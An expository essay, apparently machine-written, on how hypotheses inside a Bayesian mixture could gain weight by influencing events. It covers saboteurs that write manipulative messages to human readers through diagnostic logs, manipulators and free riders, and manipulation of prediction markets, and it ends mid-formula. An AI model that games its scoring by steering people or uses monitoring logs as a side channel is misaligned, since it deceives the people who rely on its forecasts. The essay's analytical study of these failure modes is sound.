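# Selection among hypotheses inside Bayesian mixtures: sabotage, free riding and inner agents that plan ahead

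## How a Bayesian mixture scores its hypotheses, and what partial agency means

A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses, each weighted by the probability the mixture currently gives it. After each event, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave the event a higher probability than the others did. Statisticians use such mixtures when they do not know which of several models is right. Theorists also use them as a model of ideal learning. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, where the mixture includes every computable hypothesis.

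In the textbook setting, a hypothesis has no effect on what happens. AI alignment researchers have asked what changes when a hypothesis is a running program that can affect events. Such a program might gain weight by causing events that only it predicts, even if this makes the mixture as a whole predict worse. Abram Demski named this "Bayesian evolving to extinction", after the observation that a gene can spread through a species while harming it. Related problems arise among human experts who compete for influence, with forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict, and perhaps inside neural networks. All of these problems depend on how the learner scores predictions.

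### The forecast and the update

Write $p_h(x)$ for the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives to outcome $x$ of the next event, in light of everything so far, and $w_h$ for its weight. The mixture's forecast $m(x)$, and the new weight $w_h'$ once $x$ has happened, are

$$m(x)=\sum_h w_h\,p_h(x), \qquad w_h' = w_h\,\frac{p_h(x)}{m(x)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did. Dividing one hypothesis's update by another's makes $m(x)$ cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

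$$\ln\frac{w_a'}{w_b'}-\ln\frac{w_a}{w_b}=\ln p_a(x)-\ln p_b(x).$$

The log score of $h$ is $\ln p_h(x)$. It is zero if $h$ was certain of the actual outcome $x$, and falls without limit as the probability $h$ gave to $x$ approaches zero. Its negative is the log loss, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Observing $x$ changes the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ by exactly $a$'s log score minus $b$'s.

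Suppose hypothesis A starts with weight 0.25 and B with 0.75, and tomorrow can bring rain, a dry day, hail or snow.

| Outcome | A's probability | B's probability | Mixture's probability | Mixture's log loss | A's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Dry | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.455 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Hail | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0325 | 3.43 | 0.77 |
| Snow | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 4.38 | 0.40 |

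A contributes 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 to the forecast probability of rain, and B contributes 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. If it rains, A's new weight is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. Its log-odds relative to B rise by ln 2, because A gave rain twice the probability that B did.

A also gave snow twice the probability that B did, so snow moves the weights just as far as rain, although the mixture's loss is more than six times as large. If both hypotheses had given an outcome the same probability, whether 0.9 or one in a million, the weights would not have moved. Bayes' rule has no term for how well the mixture is doing overall. Hail raises A's weight the most, because A gave it a low probability but B gave it one ten times lower. If A could cause hail, doing so would triple A's weight and give the mixture five times the loss of a rainy day.

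Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, showed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection in which types with above-average fitness become more common. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) sets out the correspondence term by term: the probability $p_h(x)$ corresponds to fitness, and the mixture's $m(x)$ to average fitness. In continuous time, the logarithm of a type's share changes at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average, which is why *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats log-odds as the natural coordinates. The correspondence holds only for pure selection in an infinite population without mutation.

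Bayesian updating has no mutation, so a mixture can only promote hypotheses it held from the start, and any hypothesis that games the update must already have some prior weight. Shalizi also called Bayesian updating an especially simple case of the replicator equation, because a hypothesis's fitness does not depend on how common it is. This no longer holds once hypotheses can influence events. If people give more attention to a hypothesis with more weight, for example, the current weights affect what happens next and therefore every hypothesis's expected score.

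### A guarantee, and what it leaves out

By the usual standard a Bayesian mixture is a very good predictor, and the proof takes two lines. Multiply the mixture's successive forecasts over a whole sequence of $n$ events. The intermediate weights cancel, and the mixture's probability $M$ for the sequence is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities $P_h$ for it, weighted by their prior weights $w_h^0$. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis $h$

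$$M(x_{1:n})=\sum_g w_g^0\,P_g(x_{1:n})\;\ge\; w_h^0\,P_h(x_{1:n}),$$

$$-\ln M(x_{1:n})\;\le\;-\ln P_h(x_{1:n})+\ln\frac{1}{w_h^0}.$$

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows this by the same argument. The excess is at most 1.39 nats for A, which has prior weight 0.25, and at most 13.8 nats for one hypothesis among a million with equal priors. These bounds on the total excess do not depend on the length of the sequence.

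The bound comes from an exact relation. Each update changes $\ln w_h$ by the log score of $h$ minus that of the mixture, so adding up the updates gives

$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of } h \;=\; \ln\frac{w_h^n}{w_h^0},$$

where $w_h^n$ is the weight of $h$ after $n$ events. Since no weight can exceed 1, the bound follows. In the hail example A's loss is 2.30 nats and the mixture's is 3.43, and the gap of 1.12 (before rounding) is the logarithm of 0.77/0.25. Gaining weight and outpredicting the mixture are the same thing.

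The proof does not depend on where the events came from or how the hypotheses arrived at their forecasts. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) applies the method, which it traces to work by DeSantis and colleagues in 1988, to "experts" who need not follow any fixed strategy. So the guarantee also covers a hypothesis that schemes, or one that has an accomplice in the outside world.

This bound limits the learner's regret, which *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) defines as the learner's total loss minus the best expert's total loss after all rounds. For a Bayesian mixture under log loss, regret never exceeds a constant. Vovk proved in 2001 that constant regret is possible only for loss functions with a property called mixability, which log loss has.

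But regret compares forecasters on the events that actually occurred. A saboteur is a hypothesis that brings about events its rivals fail to predict. Because it predicts those events itself, the mixture comes to follow it, and the mixture's regret stays small. Regret doesn't measure how much better every forecaster would have predicted if the saboteur had done nothing, so the theorem holds but gives no protection against sabotage.

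The same gap appears in work on learners that choose actions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the learner's moves, because it is calculated as if the opponent would have responded the same way to different moves. They proposed policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have suffered if it had played the best alternative sequence and the opponent had reacted to that sequence.

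Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm in their setting, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. This may be because an opponent with unlimited memory can punish one early move for ever. If the opponent remembers only a bounded number of rounds, the learner can play the same action for long stretches, which turns a guarantee of order $T^q$ for ordinary regret into one of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$ for policy regret. For example, $T^{1/2}$ becomes $T^{2/3}$.

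*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a similar restriction, under which the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last $m$ policies. Once the learner has repeated one policy $m$ times, the opponent's response settles, and the learner can see what that policy leads to. A Bayesian mixture never holds a forecast steady to find out how the world responds.

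### Acting through some channels and not others

A predictor could in principle lower its loss by fitting its forecasts to events or by fitting events to its forecasts. People normally want it to do only the first. In *Partial Agency*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Demski (2019) asked how anything can optimise in only one direction. He calls optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others partial agency. Full agency is the limiting case, in which every channel serves a single goal.

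The opening post of *Partial Agency* uses belief as its leading example. When someone's beliefs and the world disagree, the beliefs are supposed to change. A measure of the mismatch does not specify which should change, since changing the world would reduce the mismatch just as well. Preferences work the opposite way. When the world differs from what a person wants, the person tries to change the world rather than the preferences.

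Another of Demski's examples comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and Demski writes the condition as

$$a^*=\arg\max_a f(a,a^*).$$

The player's strategy affects the payoff $f$ directly and also through the other players, who know the strategy and respond to it. The player maximises $f$ while treating the others' response as fixed. In a made-up example, the payoff is $f(a,b)=6a-a^2-4b$, where $a$ is what the player does and $b$ is what the others expect. With $b$ fixed, the best choice is $a=3$. The others come to expect 3, so the player gets −3. A player who counted both effects would maximise $f(a,a)=2a-a^2$, choose $a=1$ and get 1.

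Programmers deliberately build the same asymmetry into neural networks. Training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss. A "stop-gradient" blocks that calculation along one path, so training adjusts the parameters as if the path did not exist, even though it still affects the result.

Demski added to the list an agent that leaves its own off button alone, and causal decision theory, which recognises fewer routes of influence than evidential decision theory. He presented these as "very rough intuitions" and thought the concept was probably confused. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that nobody wants to minimise the gap between belief and reality for its own sake. He argued that accuracy serves other goals, so the useful distinction is between means and ends. Demski agreed that accuracy is usually a means, but replied that the means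 still has a direction that needs explaining. His reply seems right at least for a Bayesian mixture, which has no further goal for accuracy to serve.

### Myopia as a table of weights

One way to ignore a channel of influence is to ignore the future. Demski used the term absolute myopia for choosing each output only for its immediate score. A system can be myopic in this sense and still have a perfect memory. A Bayesian mixture uses the entire past to make its next forecast, but it has no incentive to make today's forecast worse in order to improve tomorrow's.

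To cover milder cases, Demski's series uses a table of numbers $f_n(i)$, the weight given to reward $i$ in decision $n$. Under absolute myopia, $f_n(i)$ is 1 when $i=n$ and 0 otherwise. Under episodic myopia, it is 1 whenever $n$ and $i$ fall in the same episode, such as one game of chess in a long series. The table is myopic if it cannot be written as a function of $i$ alone, in which case there is no single total that all the decisions maximise.

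Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by one plus the delay before it arrives, shows how an agent's decisions at different times can conflict. Suppose an agent can have either 10 points at step 10 or 15 points at step 11. At step 1, the rewards are worth 10/10 = 1 and 15/11 ≈ 1.36, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. At step 10, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10.

Exponential discounting produces no such reversal, even though its usual formula $c^{\,i-n}$ contains $n$. The $n$ only multiplies all of decision $n$'s weights by the same factor, which changes no choice. Demski's condition should therefore read "without $n$, up to rescaling". Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved the general result that a table is consistent over time exactly when each decision's weights on the rewards still to come are a rescaled copy of the first decision's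 weights. They also showed that if the weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only consistent kind.

Even with that repair, Demski thought the table left out something he had meant to capture. It specifies which rewards a decision counts, but not how the decision may raise them. Suppose a forecaster's announcement can make itself come true, as a published prediction of a bank run might. A forecaster with absolute myopia picks output $n$ to get the highest reward $n$, so it would choose the announcement most certain to fulfil itself. Absolute myopia stops it from giving a deliberately bad forecast now to get easier questions later, but not from influencing the event it is forecasting.

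In the comments on the opening post, Wei Dai had made the related point that a trained system might be indifferent to all future questions and still interfere with the current one, for example by overwriting the memory that holds its loss. Demski agreed that myopia and one-directional fit are different properties, and that myopia may be the weaker one.

Demski also tried a broader definition, on which an agent is myopic if it refuses certain Pareto improvements. These are changes in behaviour that would improve the outcome for some decisions, as scored by their own weights, and worsen it for none. This definition can count failing to exploit self-fulfilling forecasts as a kind of myopia, which the table could not. He still found it unsatisfying because it describes a myopic agent only by what the agent fails to do.

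Neither definition settles what a learning process will produce. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses one event at a time and does no planning, but the hypotheses may be programs of any kind. Demski himself warned that indifference in a selection process does not carry over to the agents it selects. The first question is whether gaming the update rule can be selected for, so that a hypothesis gains weight by changing events rather than by predicting them better. The second is whether a myopic outer learner, the system that holds the hypotheses and updates their weights, can contain non-myopic inner agents, which choose their outputs now for what those outputs will bring them later.

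## A predictor whose hypotheses can write messages to people

In February 2020 Demski described a predictor whose hypotheses can benefit from gaming the update rule. The predictor is a Bayesian mixture with a large but fixed set of hypotheses. Besides its official forecasts, it produces diagnostic logs, which people read to see how it is working. Every hypothesis can write to these logs. A hypothesis might print a stock tip, and some readers might act on it. The logs are a side channel, meaning a way for a hypothesis to affect the world other than through its official forecast. Demski also assumed that people give more attention to messages from more probable hypotheses.

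Demski argued that a hypothesis would gain little by using its messages to make the world easier to predict, because its rivals would predict better too. It gains more from messages that lead people to do something no other hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis that sent the message gave that event a far higher probability than the rest of the mixture did, so Bayes' rule raises its weight. Demski concluded that saboteurs of this kind come to dominate the mixture over many rounds. Events then become as unpredictable for the mixture as they can be while at least one hypothesis in it still predicts them.

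A short calculation supports the claim that sabotage is advantageous, but not, in general, the claim about how unpredictable events become.

### What a saboteur gains

Write $p(x)$ for the saboteur's probability for outcome $x$, and $M(x)$ for the combined forecast of all the other hypotheses, averaged by their current weights. If $x$ happens, the saboteur's log-odds against the rest change by $\ln p(x)-\ln M(x)$, just as they would against a single rival. Now suppose that the saboteur's messages give events the distribution $q$. Its average gain per round is

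$$\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{M(x)}=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{M(x)}-\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(q,M)-\mathrm{KL}(q,p).$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(q,M)$ is the average number of extra nats a forecaster loses by announcing $M$ when events follow $q$. It is zero if $M$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise, and it becomes very large if $M$ gives almost no probability to something that $q$ makes common. So the saboteur's gain is the others' error about the world it has brought about, minus its own error. If it correctly predicts the effect of its messages, $p$ equals $q$ and the second term, its own error, is zero.

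The formula doesn't depend on how $q$ came about, so a hypothesis that has discovered a real regularity gains weight at the same rate as one that has manufactured a regularity and kept it secret. One reader of Demski's post pointed out that a learner should normally reward special knowledge, and that doing so only looks pathological when the knowledge is manufactured. He compared manufacturing knowledge to writing a story and then winning trivia contests about it.

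The formula also shows when a hypothesis gains nothing by making events easier to predict. Suppose every hypothesis gives an event a probability of 50%, and one of them then writes a message that makes the event certain. If every hypothesis predicts this effect and raises its forecast to 100%, both KL terms are zero. The mixture's loss falls from 0.69 nats to zero, but the hypothesis that wrote the message gains no weight. If only that hypothesis predicts the effect, it gains 0.69 nats over its rivals. It gains because its rivals fail to predict the message's effect, regardless of whether the message makes the event more or less predictable.

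This bears on a proposal to defend against manipulation with relative scoring. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers forecasters who predict what would follow from each of several actions, so that their forecasts influence which action a decision maker takes. A forecaster who wants a good score has a reason to steer the decision maker towards the most predictable action. Hudson proposes giving each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering towards a predictable action then helps all forecasters equally, so none of them gains from it.

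Like Hudson's rule, Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis relative to its rivals, though against their combined forecast rather than their average score. Hudson's theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(q,M)$ zero for honest rivals. Demski's argument doesn't contradict the theorem, because a saboteur depends on the others not knowing those probabilities. Hudson leaves loosening the assumption to future work. In Hudson's small simulations, forecasters with somewhat different information stayed honest, but they had no private way to change an action's consequences.

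### From a 1% event to even odds

Take an event that happens in 1% of rounds, and suppose every hypothesis except the saboteur forecasts 1%. The saboteur starts with a weight of 1%. Its messages raise the chance of the event to 50%, and it forecasts 50%. Its average gain is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,M)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.96-0.34\approx 1.61 \text{ nats per round}.$$

A weight of 1% corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.01/0.99)\approx-4.60$, so at an average gain of 1.61 nats a round, the saboteur reaches even odds in about three rounds. Luck matters over so few rounds, because the saboteur's log-odds rise by 3.91 each time the event happens and fall by 0.68 each time it doesn't. After three rounds, the saboteur has more than half the weight if the event has happened at least twice, and the probability of that is exactly one half. After ten rounds, it has more than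 half the weight if the event has happened at least three times, and the probability is about 95%.

The saboteur's gain also depends on how accurately it estimates its own influence. If it forecast a 90% chance that its messages would work when they work only half the time, $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$ would be 0.51 and its gain would fall to 1.10 nats a round. It would still win, but a round or two later.

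Before the sabotage, the mixture lost about 0.056 nats a round, which is the least any forecaster can expect to lose on an event that happens 1% of the time. Once the saboteur dominates, the mixture forecasts 50% and loses 0.69 nats a round, about twelve times as much. Its forecasts are well calibrated, since the event happens half the time, but the event is now much harder to predict.

### Surprising events need not be random

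Demski's stronger claim is that saboteurs make events as unpredictable as possible. If events follow $q$, a forecaster who announces $M$ loses $H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q,M)$ on average. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how random the events are, and even a perfect forecaster loses that much. Raising the entropy doesn't help the saboteur, because it loses $H(q)$ too, and only the KL term raises its weight.

The two parts can move in opposite directions. The table compares different degrees of control over the same 1% event. In each case the saboteur starts with a weight of 1%, and its predictions correctly account for its own influence. The number of rounds is calculated as if its log-odds grow at their average rate.

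| Chance of the event under sabotage | Saboteur's gain per round (nats) | Rounds to even odds | Mixture's loss per round once the saboteur dominates (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | about 1,170 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 32 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 1.0 | 0 |

The saboteur's gain keeps rising as the event's probability falls to zero, while the mixture's eventual loss peaks at 50% and then falls to zero. $\mathrm{KL}(q,M)$ is largest when the saboteur makes the least expected outcome certain, so a saboteur with full control would remove all randomness from the event. The mixture would lose 3.92 nats in the first round, 0.68 in the second, and almost nothing after that, for a total of 4.61 nats however long the process ran. Without sabotage it would have lost more than that after 83 rounds. The lasting damage to accuracy in the 50%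 example occurs because the saboteur's control is limited. If it could have made the event certain, it would have gained weight faster.

So one dominant saboteur can leave the world quite predictable to the mixture, though perhaps not to anyone else. It might cause events in a sequence that looks random to people but that the saboteur can compute, so the mixture would forecast them perfectly.

In another post about the same kind of predictor, Demski wrote that log loss creates an incentive to make observations surprising given current expectations, which is different from making them random. He thought repetition would still push events towards maximum randomness, but said he did not particularly trust this reasoning.

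Repetition could have that effect if new saboteurs keep appearing. Once the mixture expects the first saboteur's event, a second saboteur can gain by causing something else, and it gains most by causing the outcome to which the mixture currently assigns the lowest probability. The available gain is smallest, at $\ln n$ nats, when the mixture spreads its forecast evenly over $n$ possible outcomes. A long contest might therefore drive the mixture towards even forecasts and the events towards noise. This requires a supply of saboteurs with different secrets, and people who keep acting on challengers' messages. A single saboteur with nearly all the weight has no further reason to surprise anyone. Demski called the word "extinction" hyperbole because nothing in his model corresponds to a species dying out.

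### The same incentive in betting markets

Demski's mixture is exactly equivalent to a kind of prediction market, with traders in place of hypotheses and wealth in place of weight. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a market in which every trader follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that maximises its expected logarithm. It proves that the market price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. Once the outcome is known, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave that outcome, divided by the market's probability for it, just as Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis's weight. A Kelly trader who can secretly cause an event therefore gains money by the same formula that gives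 a saboteur more weight.

Demski had already written about this in *futarchy fix*, a post on Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets make government decisions. If the market gives an event a 10% chance, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 10 cents. The lower the probability, the larger the return to anyone who can buy the contract and make the event happen. Demski called this the entropy-market problem and noted that unpredictable acts of destruction are easier to commit than unpredictable acts of creation.

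Under one of his remedies, the buyer of a contract with price $p$ below one half puts down an additional deposit of $1-2p$ and gets it back whatever happens. The 10-cent contract now costs 90 cents and returns $1.80 if the event occurs. For prices above one half, the formula turns the deposit into a loan. Someone who forces an event then always doubles their money, whatever the contract's price, so an assassin would earn the same return as a bodyguard. Demski acknowledged the drawback that an honest trader who foresees a rare event can no longer earn a large return either. The remedy limits both traders' returns because the market, like Bayes' rule, can't distinguish foreseeing an event from causing it.

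Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company whose internal market on whether a product will launch on time gives employees a reason to sabotage the launch. They worked out which scoring rules avoid such incentives. With $n$ forecasters, any mechanism that avoids them must also, in the worst case, pay out on the order of $n$ times as much as one that does not. A Bayesian mixture rewards hypotheses with weight, which always adds up to 1, so it could not increase every hypothesis's reward.

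Real bettors respond to this incentive. In February 2026 the prediction market Polymarket launched a bet on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, argue that some bettors traded Bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds of each bet to push the price toward the side they had bet on. After the launch, net order flow in those seconds on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50%. When the bet was close to even, so that a small push could decide it, the jump was 3.9 times as large as in other periods.

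Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of five-minute periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 periods, without looking at the bets' prices or outcomes. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the unusual trading ran against it. A Kelly bettor who could raise an outcome's probability from 1% to 34%, at odds that still implied 1%, would gain 0.93 nats per bet on average, before subtracting the cost of influencing the outcome.

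The 34% doesn't prove manipulation, because heavy late trading would overturn some bets whatever the traders' motives. The price movements are better evidence. In the close contests, about a quarter of the movement in the last seconds reversed within ten seconds, whereas a response to real news should have lasted. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the bets on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared. The researchers had identified 921 accounts as manipulators. These accounts made $7.4 million in the manipulated periods of the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 over an equally long period after it. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the accounts for their past profits, and the profits of accounts that had merely been lucky would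 have fallen too.

Dai and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly found that manipulation does little harm to prediction markets. But those studies looked at traders who tried to distort the price of a bet, which lets other traders profit by correcting it. A trader who changes the outcome leaves no error to correct. The Polymarket bettors had to trade Bitcoin at unfavourable prices to influence the outcome. Demski's hypotheses lose nothing by writing messages, because Bayes' rule reduces their weight only for bad forecasts.

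### Low regret in a worse world

The loss bound for Bayesian mixtures still holds here. In the 50% example, the saboteur loses 0.69 nats every round whatever happens, or 69.3 nats over 100 rounds. Its prior weight was 1%, so the mixture can lose at most $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats more, or 73.9 in total. A hypothesis that kept forecasting 1% would lose about 231. Following the saboteur therefore greatly reduced the mixture's loss on the events that occurred. But if the saboteur had written nothing, the loss over 100 rounds would have been only about 5.6 nats.

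*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* contains a similar example. Suppose a learner finds an action that always makes its opponent impose the maximum loss on every action in the next round. By repeating that action, the learner keeps its regret constant, because every alternative looks equally bad. Arora, Dekel and Tewari comment, "It is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". In Demski's mixture, one of the hypotheses, rather than the learner, makes the others look bad.

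Policy regret takes into account how the world would have responded if the learner had acted differently, so it counts only the damage that the learner could have prevented by assigning different weights. Whether it reveals a saboteur therefore depends on whose messages people read. If they read messages only from hypotheses with non-zero weight, then under a predictor that gave the saboteur no weight, the event would have happened at its ordinary rate of 1% and the predictor would have lost 5.6 nats. The mixture's policy regret against that predictor is between 64 and 68 nats on average. If people read the saboteur's messages regardless of its weight, the event would have happened 50% of the time while the same predictor still forecast 1%. That predictor would have lost 231 nats, so the mixture's policy regret against it is negative.

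A designer can't simply require both ordinary regret and policy regret to be low, because *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a game in which this is impossible. If a player's previous two moves matched, repeating that move earns ½ and switching earns 1. If the previous two moves differed, any move earns 0. The best course is to repeat one move forever, which earns ½ a round. But ordinary regret holds past moves fixed, so it counts each of those rounds as a missed chance to earn 1. A player who keeps ordinary regret low in this game earns almost nothing.

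Arora and colleagues also proved that the conflict disappears if both players use low-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing the last few observations barely alters what they do next. This probably doesn't help here, because a saboteur need not be running such an algorithm, and Bayes' rule can multiply a hypothesis's weight by a large factor after one surprising event.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* assumes that the opponent has limited memory and that its response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. Under these assumptions, it achieves policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. People who read logs may satisfy neither condition, since someone misled by one message might ignore the logs for years. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object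 to the memory limit for a related reason, which is that one early move can change what the opponents see and so alter their play long after the limit has passed. The paper proposes a measure of regret that lets both sides respond to the history of play, and proves that achieving low regret by this measure also requires restrictions on memory.

Their example shows how using such a measure can increase players' earnings. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who keep ordinary regret low end up always defecting and each earn 0.2 a round. If both start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, they each earn 0.6 a round, although their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

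Even a perfect measure of this sort would capture only accuracy. Over 100 rounds, the mixture loses 4.6 nats when the saboteur has full control and 5.6 nats without sabotage. The sabotaged world is therefore better by any standard based on log loss, including policy regret. If the event is a daily power cut, though, that world is worse for the people who live there.

### Can a hypothesis want anything?

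The basic objection in the comments on Demski's post was that a hypothesis in probability theory is just an event. It takes no actions, so it is unclear how it could "want" a better score or print manipulative messages. Demski replied that an implementation with a rich set of hypotheses has to represent each one somehow, and may do so with code that does various things when it runs. By "want" he meant only that hypotheses which behave in a certain way tend to gain weight, so anyone who later looks at the influential hypotheses will probably find that behaviour among them.

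The derivation above seems to answer the objection, because it uses only the saboteur's forecast and the effect of its messages, and neither requires a goal. A program that prints the same sentence and forecasts 50% every day would gain weight just as fast as a scheming one if the sentence had the same effect on its readers. "Want" is shorthand for what the update rule favours, and it becomes more literal only if some hypotheses choose their messages by working out the consequences.

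Another reader replied that the fault lies in a bad implementation, which contains "players" where it should contain hypotheses. This is partly right, since Bayes' theorem remains true and a designer who cut off every side channel would prevent this kind of sabotage. Demski asked whether designers would have to give up diagnostic logs, which let people check what the system is doing. He added that even a brain has side channels, since an electroencephalogram can pick up its activity from outside. He also thought that forecasts could serve as a side channel without any logs if people use them to make decisions. Demski left open what a good implementation would need.

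The remaining objection is that a simple saboteur has no way to get started. It arose in a discussion of neural networks, where one reader could not see why training would favour a component that wrote random text to the logs. Another answered that the component could predict its own random text better than its rivals could, but he conceded that this works only if the system has to predict that text. If the text works by influencing human readers, the component has to be right about how they will react.

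Any saboteur in a Bayesian mixture is there from the start. A mindless saboteur must happen to send a message that causes an unexpected event and also happen to forecast that event. Its prior weight may be tiny, but this delays it surprisingly little. With full influence from the first round, the saboteur in the 50% example takes about nine rounds to reach even odds from a prior of one in a million, compared with three from a prior of 1%.

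Demski's own assumption about attention changes this a great deal. Suppose people act on a hypothesis's message with a probability equal to its weight, and the event is certain if they do and has its usual 1% chance if they don't. A saboteur with a weight of 1% then raises the chance of the event only from 1% to about 2%, and gains about 0.004 nats in the first round. Its influence grows with its weight, so its gains speed up. If its log-odds moved by the average amount each round, it would reach even odds after roughly 160 rounds. But for very small weights, the gain per round is proportional to the square of the weight. A saboteur that starts at one in a million would need about ten billion rounds, unless it first gained weight in the ordinary way, by forecasting well.

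## Hypotheses that make the world easier to predict, and their free riders

A saboteur gains weight by causing events that its rivals fail to predict. A hypothesis might instead make a later question easier for any hypothesis that takes its actions into account. If it has to give a bad forecast first to do this, it tends to lose weight, because other hypotheses can answer the easier question without having made that forecast.

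Demski made this argument in *Partial Agency* about supervised learning, in which a system trains on questions paired with correct answers. If a neural network's answer to one question can affect the next question, the network could do much better on the second by doing slightly worse on the first. After the second question, training strengthens the parts of the network that gave the good answer. It does not specially strengthen the parts that made the question easy, and it has already weakened those parts because they answered the first question poorly.

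The manipulation could persist if the manipulating parts also happened to give the easy answer, but Demski thought this would be fragile. If other parts can also give the easy answer, they take some of the credit for it. The manipulating parts may then not "make rent", meaning that their share of the credit may not make up for their loss on the first question. Demski compared the other parts to parasites. They are free riders because they benefit from the manipulation without taking that loss.

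In the comments, Rohin Shah attributed the effect to the common machine learning assumption that each example is an independent draw from the same source. A learner that assumes this cannot represent one answer changing the next question. Demski accepted the explanation at first, but then noticed that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume independence yet has the same property.

In Demski's Solomonoff version, the most probable hypothesis uses its large share of the official forecast to make later events easy to predict. This manipulator loses some accuracy in the process. A low-weight "parasite" predicts the easy events equally well without that loss. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses' forecasts, not how much each contributed to the mixture's output, so the parasite gains weight relative to the manipulator until the manipulator has too little weight to shift the output. He contrasted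 this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions and has to keep track of which action it took.

### How long a manipulator lasts

Suppose a mixture publishes two traffic forecasts a day. Each morning there is a 50% chance of heavy traffic, whatever the forecast. Evenings normally have the same chance. But if the published morning forecast is above 60%, enough drivers change their plans that the evening is quiet 95% of the time.

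The manipulator forecasts a 71% chance of heavy traffic every morning, although the true chance is 50%. This raises its log loss by 0.1 nats on average. It then forecasts a 95% chance of a quiet evening, which lowers its log loss by 0.5 nats compared with a forecast of 50%. An ignorant hypothesis forecasts 50% both times. A free rider forecasts 50% in the morning, then uses what the mixture has published to forecast a quiet evening with the same confidence as the manipulator.

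While the manipulation works, the manipulator gains 0.4 nats a day on the ignorant hypothesis and loses 0.1 nats a day to the free rider. After 100 days, its odds relative to the free rider have fallen by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The table shows what happens if the manipulator starts with 90% of the weight, the ignorant hypothesis with 10%, and the free rider with one part in a million.

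| Days | Manipulator's weight | Free rider's weight | Ignorant hypothesis's weight | Published morning forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.0001% | 10% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.0003% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 100 | 97.6% | 2.4% | almost 0 | 71% |
| 120 | 84.7% | 15.3% | almost 0 | 68% |
| 130 | 67.0% | 33.0% | almost 0 | 64% |
| 139 | 45.3% | 54.7% | almost 0 | 59.6% |

After 100 days the manipulator has eliminated the ignorant hypothesis, and the free rider's 22,000-fold gain has brought it only 2.4% of the weight. About 40 days later, the manipulator's weight falls below 47%. It can then no longer push the published forecast above 60%, so drivers stop reacting and evenings go back to a 50% chance of heavy traffic. The manipulator still loses 0.1 nats a day on its morning forecasts, but they no longer make the evenings easier to predict. After another 50 days it has about half a percent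 of the weight.

These figures hold if the log-odds move by their average amount every day. Ordinary random variation could easily make the collapse come 50 days earlier or later.

The free rider catches up after a number of pairs of rounds equal to

$$\frac{\ln(\text{manipulator's prior weight}\,/\,\text{free rider's prior weight})}{\text{manipulator's cost per pair}},$$

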